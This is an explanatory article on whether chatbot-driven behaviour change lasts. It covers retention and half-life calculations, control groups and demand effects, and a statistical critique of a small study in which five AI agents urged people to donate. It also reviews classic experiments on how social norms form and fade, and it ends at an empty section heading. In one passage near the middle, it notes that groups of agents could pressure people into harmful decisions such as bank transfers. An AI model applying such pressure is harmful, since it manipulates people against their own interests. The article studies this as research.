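# Do the effects of AI interventions on behaviour last? What short laboratory studies can and cannot show

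## What persistence means and how it is measured

A behavioural intervention is a deliberate attempt to change what people think or do, such as a letter about energy use, a course, a reminder or a conversation. Researchers have tested whether chatbots built on large language models can change political opinions, belief in misinformation, charitable giving and exercise. Persistence is how much of a change remains after the session that produced it ends.

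The usual experiment is a single short session in which people answer some questions, talk with an AI system and answer the questions again. For example, in *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, Feng, Song and colleagues (2025) had participants discuss charity with five AI agents for about 28 minutes. They concluded that such systems can help to influence behaviour, and named the single brief interaction as a key limitation. Measurements taken during the session cannot show whether people behaved differently afterwards.

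Most laboratory studies last hours or weeks, while people use interactive AI for months or years, as Yulu Pi points out in AIhub's *Governing the rise of interactive AI will require behavioral insights* (2026). *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025), which drew on a workshop with 13 specialists, argues that surveys, interviews and randomised trials often fail to capture relationships that develop over time. That seems too hard on randomised trials, which can run for a year and yield a snapshot only if researchers stop measuring when the session ends. Political scientists had the same argument about survey experiments well before chatbots. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) quotes a complaint from 2007 that the periods that matter are "weeks, or months, not minutes".

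### One exposure, continued exposure, withdrawal

"Does it last?" can mean three different things. One is how much of the change remains a week or a month after a person talks with a chatbot once and never goes back to it. Experiments on AI persuasion that include a follow-up, meaning a later measurement of the same people, mostly measure this.

When exposure continues, as with a monthly letter or daily conversations with a chatbot, the response may build up, hold steady or weaken through habituation, which is a reduced response to a repeated stimulus. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), a study of partisan media, treats decay after one exposure and accumulation over several as separate assumptions that both need testing.

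In a withdrawal study, researchers remove an intervention that people have lived with for some time and continue measuring. In their work on household energy use, Allcott and Rogers (2012) called the saving under continued treatment "durability" and the saving after treatment stopped "persistence", and they found both. In *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (2014), they estimated that the saving decayed by 10 to 20 percent a year after a two-year programme of mailed reports. Frey and Rogers (2014), in *Persistence*, also reserve the word for what remains after an intervention stops, and attribute it to habits, changed thinking, changed future costs and outside reinforcement. Coppock, however, uses "persistence" for what remains about ten days after a survey that took most people five to ten minutes. A figure for one of these situations can't be used to estimate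 the other.

Researchers can also mistake people's performance with an AI tool for learning. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged true and false information before, during and after chatbot help in sessions over four weeks. The chatbot consistently corrected their mistakes during the conversations, but their unassisted accuracy later in each session fell by 7.7 percentage points from one session to the next.

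### Attitudes, intentions and behaviour

Suppose an AI conversation is meant to get office workers to drink their coffee from a china mug instead of a paper cup. "Paper cups are wasteful" expresses an attitude, which is an evaluation of something. "I'll ask for a mug next week" expresses an intention. The workers' actual choices, recorded at the café's till, are behaviour.

Researchers cannot assume that attitudes and behaviour change together. In *Norms in the Wild*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri reviews evidence that general attitudes and behaviour correlate weakly if at all, although an attitude toward a specific act predicts that act better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites a classic case from 1934, in which Richard LaPiere found widespread anti-Chinese attitudes in the United States but tolerant treatment of Chinese people.

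Published studies can label their measures loosely. Feng and colleagues call the position of one donation slider both an intention and "actual donation behavior". *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) treats opinions and donations as separate outcomes. When the researchers recontacted people in September 2026, they could still detect a small effect on opinions, but they could detect no effect on a new donation decision about 4.5 months after the conversation. These were separate studies with different delays, so the contrast does not prove that opinions outlast behaviour, but it does show why a result for one cannot stand in for the other.

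Calculating persistence also requires measuring the same outcome at both times. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Makes Educational Interventions Stick?* defines fade-out as a decline in treatment effects on measures of the same construct. If a study measures intentions on the day and till receipts a month later, the ratio of the two effects is meaningless.

### What the comparison group does

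An effect is a difference in outcomes between groups. Researchers randomly assign participants to a treated group, which gets the intervention, or a control group, which does not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them is due to either the treatment or chance. Researchers use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance alone could plausibly produce. When the outcome is a percentage, the effect is measured in percentage points. If 52 percent of the treated group and 40 percent of the control group ask for a mug, the effect is 12 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 30 percent.

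The control group shows what would have happened to the treated people without the intervention, so it must be measured again at follow-up. Education Next's *Why Do Most Education Interventions Fade Out Over Time?* explains that an effect can vanish even when the treated children have forgotten nothing, because the control group has caught up.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that participants whom a chatbot had persuaded to lower their ratings still held the new ratings about two weeks later, and it counts this as persistence. Because people who give a high rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time (regression to the mean), the study compared these participants with controls whose initial ratings were above 5. The controls' ratings also fell over the two weeks, so part of the effect was lost if it is measured as the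 difference between the groups.

What the control group does during the session also matters. An active control group has a similar session without the ingredient under test, such as a chat with the same AI system about a neutral subject. This controls for the attention, the novelty and the effort of typing for ten minutes. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) shows how much the choice of comparison can change the answer. An AI tutor at first corrected false beliefs better than a textbook passage did. Two months later its lead had shrunk, but both still beat a neutral control. The correction therefore lasted to a degree, while the advantage of dialogue over reading mostly did not last as well.

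Random assignment does not remove demand effects, which are changes in answers or behaviour that participants make because they guess what the researcher wants. Participants can easily guess this after half an hour of talk about the merits of mugs. Coppock lists demand effects among the possible reasons why treatment effects fade, since people may feel the pressure right after treatment but not days later. In that case the follow-up is more accurate, and the effect appears to decay because the first measurement was inflated. Demand effects could also persist until the follow-up if people remember what the researcher seemed to want. Coppock checked for this in one experiment by showing half the sample another opinion article at follow-up, and found a negligible difference.

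### Retention and half-life

Write E(0) for the immediate effect, the difference between the groups at the end of the session, and E(t) for the difference after a delay t. Retention is their ratio:

R(t) = E(t) / E(0)

Coppock estimated this ratio in 18 experiments and found that on average about half of the immediate effect remained after some ten days. The simplest model of what happens in between is exponential decay, in which the effect loses the same fraction of its current size in every equal stretch of time:

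E(t) = E(0) × e^(−λt), with half-life h = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.693 / λ

Here λ is the rate of decay and h is the time in which the effect halves. An equivalent form is R(t) = 2^(−t/h).

In the café example, 40 percent of each group ask for a mug before the conversation. Right after it, 52 percent of the treated group and 40 percent of the controls do, so E(0) is 12 points. Thirty days later the figures are 46 and 43 percent, so E(30) is 3 points and retention is 25 percent. If the decay is exponential, the effect has halved twice in 30 days and its half-life is 15 days. Someone who looked only at the treated group would see its rise shrink from 12 points to 6 and report 50 percent retention, because they would miss the 3-point rise among the controls.

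That "if" carries a lot of weight. Each row below starts at 12 points and passes through 3 points on day 30.

| Invented course of the effect (percentage points) | End of session | Day 7 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay, half-life 15 days | 12 | 8.7 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 9 points fade with a half-life of 2 days, 3 points stay | 12 | 3.8 | 3 | 3 |
| Steady loss of 0.3 points a day until nothing remains | 12 | 9.9 | 3 | 0 |

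A study with one immediate measurement and one follow-up on day 30 cannot distinguish between different patterns of decline, which have different implications for whether any effect remains after three months. An exponential curve can pass through any two positive, declining values, so its fit to these measurements is not evidence that the decline is exponential.

Real effects depart from the simple exponential curve. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated that the persuasive effect of advertising in the 2000 US presidential election had a half-life of about four days, yet some of the effect survived for at least six weeks. Pure exponential decay at that rate would have left less than a tenth of one percent by then, so most of the effect must have faded fast while a small part hardly faded. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues describe another departure, the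 sleeper effect, in which a message has more influence after a delay than it had at first.

The half-life also helps explain why continued exposure needs its own test. Suppose each daily message adds the same amount and each addition has a half-life of four days. The total climbs to about 6.3 times the effect of a single message and stays there while the messages continue. Anyone measuring during that time would see a stable change, but half of it would be gone four days after the last message. Hill and colleagues note more generally that a steady flow of communication can sustain short-lived effects.

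Retention is unstable when E(0) is close to zero, so it is worth calculating only when the initial effect was clear. It also describes the group, not its individual members. Coppock gives the example of a treatment that moves half the sample by one point at first but not later, and the other half by one point later but not at first. Retention is then 100 percent, although nobody's initial change lasted.

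Statistical significance is a poor substitute for the ratio. In one older experiment that Coppock discusses, a way of framing a bill raised support by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 points ten days later. Only about half the participants came back for the later measurement, a loss known as attrition. The later figure was not significantly different from either zero or 0.71, so the experiment could not rule out that the effect had disappeared or that it had not changed.

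Findings that an effect lasts need the same care. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a retention ratio of 1.02 after 14 days, with no detectable decay, but the confidence interval allows for a loss of almost half the initial effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after one month and also calls the change durable, so the word conveys very little without the delay and the ratio.

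### Norms, habits and convictions

When an intervention targets a social norm, it is less obvious what should persist. In *Norm nudging*, Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe most people in their reference network follow it and most of those people think they ought to follow it. The reference network is whoever matters to the person in that choice, such as colleagues or family.

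In experiments, "descriptive norm" usually means what people believe others in their group do, and "injunctive norm" means what people believe others in the group think one should do. Bicchieri calls these beliefs empirical and normative expectations. She finds the common use of "descriptive norm" too vague and reserves the term for behaviour that people prefer only if others do it too, like driving on a particular side of the road. Her narrower definition draws attention to this conditional preference, which questionnaires can miss. A person may come to believe that everyone else donates but not care, and then the belief will not change how much they give.

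Three colleagues at the café all ask for a mug. Ruth does it out of habit, because she likes the feel of china. Omar thinks it is wrong to throw away a cup after ten minutes, whatever other people do. Lena does it because everyone in the office does, and because she has seen the looks people get for using a paper cup. If all three moved to an office where people use paper cups and nobody minds, Ruth and Omar would still ask for a mug, but Lena would switch to a paper cup, because only she was following a social norm.

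Till records could not have distinguished them, on the first day or a year later, so lasting behaviour alone is not evidence of a lasting norm. In *Diagnosing Norms*, Bicchieri suggests asking people what they would do if most of their reference network behaved differently. She considers an experiment more precise. Researchers tell some participants what others have done, tell a control group nothing, and check whether the two groups choose differently.

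## One half-hour chat with AI agents about giving to charity

Campaigns that appeal to social norms usually tell people something true about a group they belong to, for example that most of their neighbours recycle. These campaigns struggle when most neighbours don't recycle, or when people don't think of their neighbours as their group. Feng and colleagues asked whether AI agents could serve as the group instead. If five chatbots all favour giving to charity, a person talking with them may feel that giving is expected, even though no human group expects it. The researchers tested this idea of a "virtual" norm with donations to Save the Children.

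### The experiment

Feng and colleagues recruited 34 people through CloudResearch, an online service that finds study participants, and paid each of them $5. Participants read about the charity's work and then set a slider between $0 and $5 to show how much they would give. The researchers told them this amount would come out of their payment.

They then joined a group chat with five agents about donations and children's welfare. Half of the participants, chosen at random, met agents who resembled them in ethnicity, gender, age and occupation. The other half met agents with randomly chosen identities that differed from their own. Some of the agents' messages came from scripts that the researchers had adapted from earlier work on persuading people to donate. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, generated the others, tailoring them to what the participant wrote. Afterwards participants set the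 slider again and answered questions about norms and pressure.

The researchers excluded five people who failed attention checks, which catch participants who are not reading. The published percentages imply that 13 people remained in the group with similar agents and 16 in the group with dissimilar ones.

| Measure | Similar agents | Dissimilar agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gift before the chat | $0.23 | $0.16 |
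| Mean gift after the chat | $1.04 | $0.38 |
| People who raised their gift | 8 of 13 (62%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Descriptive norm score | 6.21 | 5.31 |
| Injunctive norm score | 6.50 | 5.35 |
| Subjective norm score (felt pressure to do as the group does) | 6.29 | 5.38 |
| Peer pressure score | 4.75 | 3.11 |
| Conformity score | 4.97 | 3.27 |

The scores probably ran from 1 to 7, and all five differences between the groups were statistically significant. The test results for the gifts imply that nobody gave less after the chat than before. Those who gave more added about $1.30 on average in the group with similar agents and about $0.90 in the other group.

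When the researchers asked people what had influenced their decision, four mentioned feeling pressured. One thought that "if others are doing it, I should do the same", and another felt pressure "because everyone else was". A further participant said that the agents made good points and that their unanimity conveyed confidence. Two of the four who mentioned pressure had met similar agents and two dissimilar ones. That even split doesn't match the gap in the pressure scores, but four remarks are too few to contradict it.

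### What the comparison isolates

Participants with similar agents gave $0.81 more after the chat than before, and those with dissimilar agents gave $0.22 more. Because participants were randomly assigned to the two groups, the $0.59 difference estimates how much more they gave because the agents were similar to them. We cannot tell how much of either increase the chat itself caused, because every participant had the chat.

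Gifts could have risen for reasons other than the agents' arguments. People had more time to think about the charity, and a demand effect was likely because they were asked the same question again straight after a discussion in favour of giving. An active control group would have shown how much gifts rise without those arguments.

White, Allen and colleagues (2025) did include a control conversation in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*. Their 1,952 participants divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation. A persuasive conversation with an AI system increased donations to the foundation by 46.6 percent, and a fixed AI-written message increased them by 28.7 percent. These percentages do not apply to Feng's slider, because moving a dollar between two charities is easier than giving up one's own pay. The study does show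 that an AI system can shift donations within one session by argument, without a group of agents that all donate.

That matters because Feng's agents gave arguments as well as agreeing. Their scripts drew on a collection of conversations in which one person urges another to give part of a study payment to Save the Children. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) reprints some of these conversations, in which the persuader explains, for instance, that 86 percent of donations go directly to programmes that help children. A participant who heard something like this may have given more because of what they learned about the charity, regardless of how many agents were in the chat or what the agents did with their own imaginary money.

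An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), dealt with this problem better. It had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The arguments were the same in every condition, and a lone agent presented all of them. When the agents disagreed with them, participants moved 0.51 points toward the three agents on a six-point scale, but 0.16 points away from the single agent. Participants also felt more pressure to agree when there were more agents, and one compared the five agents to a high school clique. But participants did not rate the agents' information as more influential when there were more of them.

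So a group of agents probably does add something to the arguments, and it seems to be pressure, but the evidence is mixed. When the two topics were analysed separately, the extra opinion change appeared for only one, and five agents did not clearly change opinions more than a single agent did, perhaps because unanimous opposition from five provoked resistance. *The More, The Stronger?* (2025), by contrast, found stronger opinion change with five agents than with one when people discussed two paintings. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews two robot versions of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people give a judgement after hearing others agree on a wrong one. People conformed to the robots in only one of the two.

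Researchers can also hold the number of agents constant and vary how much they agree. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), all three agents opposed the participant in one condition and only one did in another. A donation study could do the same by having some of the agents keep their money.

### How firm the numbers are

The gap between 62 and 25 percent is based on only 12 people who raised their gifts. Feng and colleagues compared the groups with a chi-square test and reported a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect. The chi-square test gives only a rough approximation of this probability in small samples, so *Choosing statistical test* recommends Fisher's exact test for small groups and accepts the chi-square test above about 60 people.

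Fisher's test counts possibilities. Suppose that the kind of agent made no difference, so that the same 12 of the 29 people would have raised their gifts in either group. Random assignment then decided how many of the 12 ended up among the 13 people with similar agents. The probability that exactly k of them did is

P(k) = C(13, k) × C(16, 12 − k) / C(29, 12)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. For the observed eight this gives 0.045, and for eight or more it gives 0.054. A two-sided test also counts results in the opposite direction that are no more likely than the observed one. Here those are the cases in which two, one or none of the 12 had similar agents, and they add 0.013. The total is 0.067, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

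| Test of 8 of 13 against 4 of 16 | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Chi-square, uncorrected (the published test) | 0.047 |
| Chi-square with Yates's correction for small samples | 0.108 |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.067 |
| Fisher's exact test, "mid-p" version | 0.044 |

This does not refute the finding. Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, show that one small table can yield several different p-values, and that Fisher's test is conservative, meaning it raises false alarms less often than its nominal rate. The mid-p version corrects for this by counting only half the probability of the observed result, and here it gives a p-value just below 0.05. The data are weak enough that the choice of test decides whether the result counts as significant. A single participant could also have changed the outcome. If one of the eight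 had left the slider where it was, Fisher's test would have given 0.14 and the published test 0.11.

Feng and colleagues did not report a test of whether the two groups gave different amounts. They tested the rise within each group and found it significant with similar agents and "marginally significant" with dissimilar ones, but these separate tests don't show whether the groups differed. A rough comparison using the published means and standard deviations gives a difference of $0.66 in gifts after the chat, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −$0.18 to $1.50. The rise within the group with similar agents is much less likely to be due to chance, though its cause remains unclear. If people had been equally likely to move the slider up or down, the probability of all eight changes going the same way would have been 1 in 128.

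The exclusions may also have biased the result. The researchers assigned 17 people to each group, so they apparently dropped four with similar agents and only one with dissimilar agents. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain that dropping people because of something the treatment may have affected can bias a result in either direction and by any amount. If five agents made to look like them irritated some people, who then stopped reading and failed a check, the group with similar agents would have lost the people it was least likely to persuade, while comparable people stayed in the other group. Giving participants the checks before the treatment begins avoids this problem.

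If all five people had stayed in the study, the gap between the groups could have been anywhere from 18 percentage points (8 of 17 against 5 of 17) to 47 (12 of 17 against 4 of 17). If none of the five had raised their gift, Fisher's test would have given a p-value of 0.28.

### A norm or an audience

Even with thousands of participants, the questionnaire would not show what kind of change had taken place. In one item, people rated whether they felt pressured to donate "when the agents in my group are donating". Someone could agree strongly and still feel no pressure the next morning, when there are no agents and no group. The descriptive norm score has a similar weakness. The agents had supported donation throughout the chat, so a participant who reported that the group donates may just have been describing what the agents said.

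Feng and colleagues found that, after the chat, participants who had talked with similar agents scored higher on perceived norms than those who had talked with dissimilar ones. They conclude that the chat increased perceived norms, but the published scores can't show an increase because they include no measurement from before the chat. Participants could not have rated agents they had not yet met. The agents belonged to a participant's reference network, in Bicchieri's sense, for half an hour at most.

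People often go along with an audience without changing their minds, which psychologists call compliance. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, built a model of door-to-door fundraising that separates compliance from wanting to give. Leaving out gifts by post, the satisfaction a person gets from giving an amount g is

U(g) = u(W − g) + a × v(g) − s(g)

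Here W is the person's money, u is the value of what they keep, v is the value they see in the gift, and a is how much they care about the charity. The last term, s(g), is the discomfort of giving too little. It equals S × (m − g) for gifts below some respectable amount m, where S measures the strength of the pressure. When nobody is at the door, s(g) is zero.

To test the model, the researchers sent fundraisers to 7,668 households near Chicago in 2008. Some households got a flyer the day before announcing the visit, and some of the flyers had a box people could tick to decline it. The box reduced giving by 28 to 42 percent, and nearly all of the reduction was in gifts of up to $10. People who wanted to give but disliked callers could have sent money by post or online, but only one household did.

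A chat with five agents could raise a, by making people care more about children in need, or it could add social pressure, S. Either would move the slider, but only a higher a would last until an appeal from the same charity arrived in the post a week later. Every gift in Feng's experiment was $5 or less, the range in which pressure mattered most in Chicago. The participants' remarks fit both explanations, since some mentioned pressure and one praised the agents' points. People may also feel less embarrassed in front of software than in front of a neighbour on the doorstep.

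Giving under pressure could still have lasting consequences. In *New Research Could Help Nonprofits Attract Millions of Online Donors*, Savchuk (2024) quotes the economist Susan Athey, who argues that "getting people over the hump to donate creates a relationship with them". If she is right, some people might keep giving after the pressure has gone. Feng's experiment ended too early to show whether they do.

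The researchers call the work a preliminary exploration, note that "social norm development typically unfolds over time" and suggest long-term studies of whether the influence continues. They add that people's finances, mood and history of giving probably affected the gifts, and that the sample was too small to examine this. The paper's title makes a much bolder claim, that multi-agent systems "shape social norms".

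### The case for short experiments

Half-hour experiments are still worth running. Feng's 34 participants cost $5 each, or $170 in total, and a laboratory can test many ideas this way for the price of following one group of people for a year. Most ideas fail, and if lookalike agents had made no difference to gifts minutes after the chat, few people would pay for a long trial of them. Short experiments also help researchers keep up with changing technology. Feng's poster appeared in October 2025, and the study used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. If the study had also followed people for a year, that model would have been even older by the time the results appeared.

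Short experiments can also isolate a cause cleanly. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested whether AI-written appeals raise more money than human ones. In two experiments with 658 and 642 people, each participant read six short social media posts for six charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Humans wrote three of the posts, and GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, wrote the other three. In each set of three, one post was generic, one suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one suited somebody quite different. The charities rotated through these six conditions, and participants did not know who had written each post.

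The AI-written posts raised more money in both experiments, though the differences were small. Ten cents is a very low stake, and the result doesn't show how people would give a month later. But a difference in donations is unlikely to be due to the charity, the reader's generosity or a suspicion of machines, because the design balances or hides all three. Inattentive participants are also less of a problem with this design. Caffier and colleagues dropped 67 people from the first experiment for giving identical ratings throughout, which removed the same people from every condition because every participant had seen all six kinds of post. Payments to participants in that experiment totalled less than $800.

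Another good reason to run such studies is that they can give early warning of misuse. Song and colleagues found that groups of agents could sway people who knew they were talking to AI, so labelling the agents as bots may not be enough protection. Feng and colleagues warn that similar systems could press people into decisions against their own interests. Many harmful decisions, such as making a bank transfer or signing a document, take only a moment, so a swindler doesn't need the victim to stay persuaded the next day.

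Some useful interventions also need only an immediate effect. Online shops often invite customers to add a small donation as they pay, and Savchuk reports on very large experiments with PayPal users in which small changes to the request increased giving. Customers decide within seconds, while the request is still on the screen, so the effect doesn't need to outlast the purchase. A sign at a café's till that reads "Mug or paper cup?" could work in the same way for as long as it stays up. Its immediate effect is the right thing to measure, but one morning's sales cannot show whether regular customers still notice the sign after passing it forty times.

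## How social norms form and last in groups

The group of agents ceased to exist when the donation chat ended. Among people, norms usually form in groups that keep meeting, and psychologists have studied such groups in laboratories since the 1930s. In some experiments a norm lasted long after the group had dispersed, while in others it gradually faded after the members or the conditions changed.

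### A point of light in a dark room

In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), the psychologist Muzafer Sherif used a visual illusion to watch people form a standard where they had none. A small, motionless light in a completely dark room seems to drift, because viewers have nothing to compare its position with. People disagree widely about how far it appears to move.

He began with 19 people who each sat alone in the dark and estimated the movement 100 times. Each person's estimates clustered around their own value, with personal medians ranging from 0.36 to 9.62 inches.

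Sherif then ran eight pairs and eight groups of three, with sessions on different days. Members called out their estimates in any order, and each gave 100 per session. Half of the groups started with a session alone and then had three together. The other half had three sessions together and then one alone. His figures for the pairs give these averages, with four pairs in each row:

| Average gap between the two members' medians (inches) | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
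|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began alone, then judged together | 4.38 (alone) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Began together, then judged alone | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.45 (alone) |

When people who had formed a standard together later judged alone, their estimates differed by 0.45 inches, about a tenth of the gap between people who had never heard each other's estimates. Their estimates had started to drift apart, but only slightly. Nobody else was calling out numbers in that last session, so pressure from the other members cannot explain why the estimates stayed close. Only about a quarter of the participants thought the others had influenced them at all.

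In the same paper, however, Sherif also tested four people alone three times within a week, and they kept to their private standards too. One had medians of 3.62, 2.95 and 3.37 inches, and another had medians of 0.67, 0.55 and 0.58. So the group determined which standard a person acquired, but people may hold on to whatever standard they form first, whether they form it alone or in a group.

Rohrer, Baron and colleagues (1954), in *The stability of autokinetic judgments*, extended the delay to about a year and reported that people's judgments still reflected those of their old group. If so, a short session can have an effect that lasts a year. But the task may have made the effect unusually likely to last. Participants were unlikely to judge lights in dark rooms during that year, so nothing contradicted their old estimate or gave them a reason to drop it. In contrast, someone who has agreed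 to give to charity will soon meet friends who don't give, and will notice that they have less money themselves.

The estimate that lasted was also not a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because people kept to it even when no group was left to expect it of them. It resembles Ruth's habit of asking for a china mug more than Lena's wish to fit in.

### Replacing the members one by one

Groups at work or school lose members and gain new ones, so a norm can disappear from a group even if no individual gives it up.

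*An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* (1937) describes a later version of Sherif's experiment, in which a confederate, a person who secretly works with the researcher, pushed another participant toward a chosen standard. In 1961, Jacobs and Campbell used a visual illusion to test whether a group's norm would outlast the people who introduced it. They filled most of each starting group with confederates, who announced estimates far above what people normally report. The ordinary members went along with them. The researchers then replaced the confederates with new participants, and kept replacing the longest-serving members after the last confederate had left.

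The exaggeration persisted for several of these "generations" after the confederates were gone. People were passing on a standard they had learned from others, who had learned it themselves. But each generation reported somewhat smaller movements than the one before, and eventually the estimates returned to normal.

A simple model shows why this happens. Suppose each newcomer sits with one experienced member and gives 80 percent weight to what that person says and 20 percent to what they see for themselves. After one replacement, 80 percent of the exaggeration remains, after two, 64 percent remains, and after n, the remaining fraction is 0.8ⁿ. The exaggeration therefore halves about every three replacements. Because this decay depends on the number of newcomers rather than on time, a group with the same members could keep the norm for a year, as Rohrer's participants did, while a group with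 rapid turnover would lose it in an afternoon.

Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone cannot sustain an arbitrary tradition, because each newcomer shifts it slightly toward what people would do without it. They inferred that traditions that do last must have some value of their own. Weick and Gilfillan later found support for this when they introduced strategies for solving a task. Successive generations passed on one that worked well but quickly abandoned a more complicated one.

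### How a minority overturns a convention

Newcomers to Jacobs and Campbell's groups lost nothing by reporting what they saw, but with many conventions, such as driving on one side of the road, people are worse off simply for acting differently from others. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, created a convention of this kind and measured how many dissenters were needed to overturn it.

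Researchers recruited 194 people online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30. In every round, software paired the members of each group at random and showed them the same photograph of a face, and each player typed a name for it. If their names matched, both players earned ten cents. If not, both lost ten cents. Players saw their partner's answer but not the rest of the group's, and they did not know how large the group was. Even so, every group soon settled on a single name.

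Confederates in each group then all began typing a different name and stuck to it whatever happened. In five groups, they made up 21 percent of the members or less and failed to establish the new name. A few people switched to it but later switched back, and on average only 6 percent of the ordinary members were using it at the end. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent and succeeded every time, with at least 72 percent of the ordinary members adopting the new name. In one comparison between two groups, the group that succeeded had just one more confederate than the group that failed.

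Centola and colleagues explain this with a model of memory in which each person uses the name they have heard most often in their last M encounters. With M set to about 12, the model correctly predicted about 80 percent of the names people typed.

The threshold follows from the rule. Let C be the fraction of the group that is committed to the new name, and x the fraction of everyone else currently using it. The probability that the next partner uses the new name is

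q = C + (1 − C) × x

An ordinary member adopts the new name if it makes up more than half of the last twelve they heard. If a coin toss settles ties, the fraction of ordinary members using it after another stretch of play is, in a large group,

x′ = P(more than 6 of 12) + ½ × P(exactly 6 of 12)

where each of the twelve is the new name with probability q.

Before anyone has switched, x is zero. If 20 percent of the group is committed, about 1 percent of the ordinary members will by chance have met enough committed members to switch. Their switching raises q slightly, and x rises to just under 2 percent and stops. If 25 percent is committed, x rises to 3 percent, then 5, then 7, and so on until everyone has switched. The largest committed minority that fails to convert the whole group is 24.2 percent. Centola and colleagues found the same threshold by simulating large groups (*Supplementary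 Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, 2018).

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If people remember their last 100 encounters, the minority has to reach about 40 percent. If they like the new name twice as much as the old one, less than 10 percent is enough. Centola and colleagues say that 25 percent is not a universal value, and that emotional attachment to an established behaviour can add resistance that was absent from their game.

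The confederates kept typing the new name until the game ended, so the experiment did not test whether the convention would have survived without them. The model predicts that it would have. If C drops to zero when most people already use the new name, the same equation takes x up to 100 percent, because everyone remembers the new name and would lose money by returning to the old one. People did drift back in Jacobs and Campbell's illusion experiment, where nothing penalised them for doing so. The five agents in the donation chat were far above any threshold while the chat lasted, but a person who forms expectations from recent encounters would soon have newer encounters to base them on.

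### A month of daily decisions

Nobody has a strong personal reason to prefer one name for a photograph over another. Norms about giving are harder to sustain because each person would be better off if only the others gave. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) reports a 30-day study of this kind of conflict with 286 people living in Spain.

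On 28 of those days, the software sorted people into new groups of six. Everyone received 100 points and decided how many to contribute to a common pot, with no refunds. If the pot reached 300 points, people kept the points they had held back. Otherwise, they lost those points with a probability of 0.9 in the high-risk condition and 0.6 in the low-risk one. Afterwards, people saw the other group members' contributions, without names.

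Every day the researchers also asked participants how much they expected the others to pay and how much they thought the others believed one should pay. These are the two expectations in Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. On eight of the days, people also stated in advance what they would pay under four different circumstances. The average answers were as follows:

| | Most think one should pay less than 50 | Most think one should pay 50 or more |
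|---|---|---|
| Most pay less than 50 | 33.9 | 48.7 |
| Most pay 50 or more | 43.6 | 51.7 |

Both expectations changed what people paid. Other people's opinions mattered more than their behaviour, even though opinions had no effect on anyone's points. Responses varied widely between people. About 37 percent of participants did not respond to either expectation, and 26 percent paid less when others paid more. Only 11 percent gave similar weight to both, although 77 percent paid at least slightly more when they thought the others approved of it.

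The researchers scored the strength of the norm by how closely people's expectations agreed, how accurate those expectations were and how narrow a range of payments they covered. Random answers would have scored 0.42. The scores were 0.80 at high risk and 0.72 at low risk. Groups also reached 300 points more often at high risk (75 percent of the time) than at low risk (48 percent).

After 14 rounds the risk changed. Where it rose, contributions went up to the high-risk level the next day. Where it fell, people contributed 49.3 points on average the next day, compared with the 46.7 that people who had played at low risk from the start were contributing by the end of their first 14 rounds. Contributions then fell by about a third of a point a day, and at that rate the 2.6-point difference would have lasted about eight days. A norm that had formed over two weeks therefore slowed the adjustment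 by roughly a week once the conditions that supported it had weakened.

That estimate is rough. The researchers ran the two orders as separate sessions, one in June and one in September 2018, so other differences between the sessions may have contributed to it. The difference in how the two sessions reacted on the first day after the change was also of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051).

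Participants could punish each other only once, on the last day, when they took an average of 6.2 points from people who had paid less than 50 and 2.3 from people who had paid exactly 50. Cooperation had already lasted 28 days without punishment, so expectations alone can apparently sustain a norm for that long, at least when failure is expensive.

In 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, members of the same team repeated the experiment with new people from the same population, as described in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* (2024). The pandemic mostly had no visible effect, although the theory behind the first study holds that threats make norms stricter. According to FORRT's *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, contributions and views of how much one should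 contribute were similar in both years. The rules of the game may explain some of this stability. Six people who need 300 points will easily settle on 50 each, and a new group can work that out without learning it from anyone.

### Fifty-six schools

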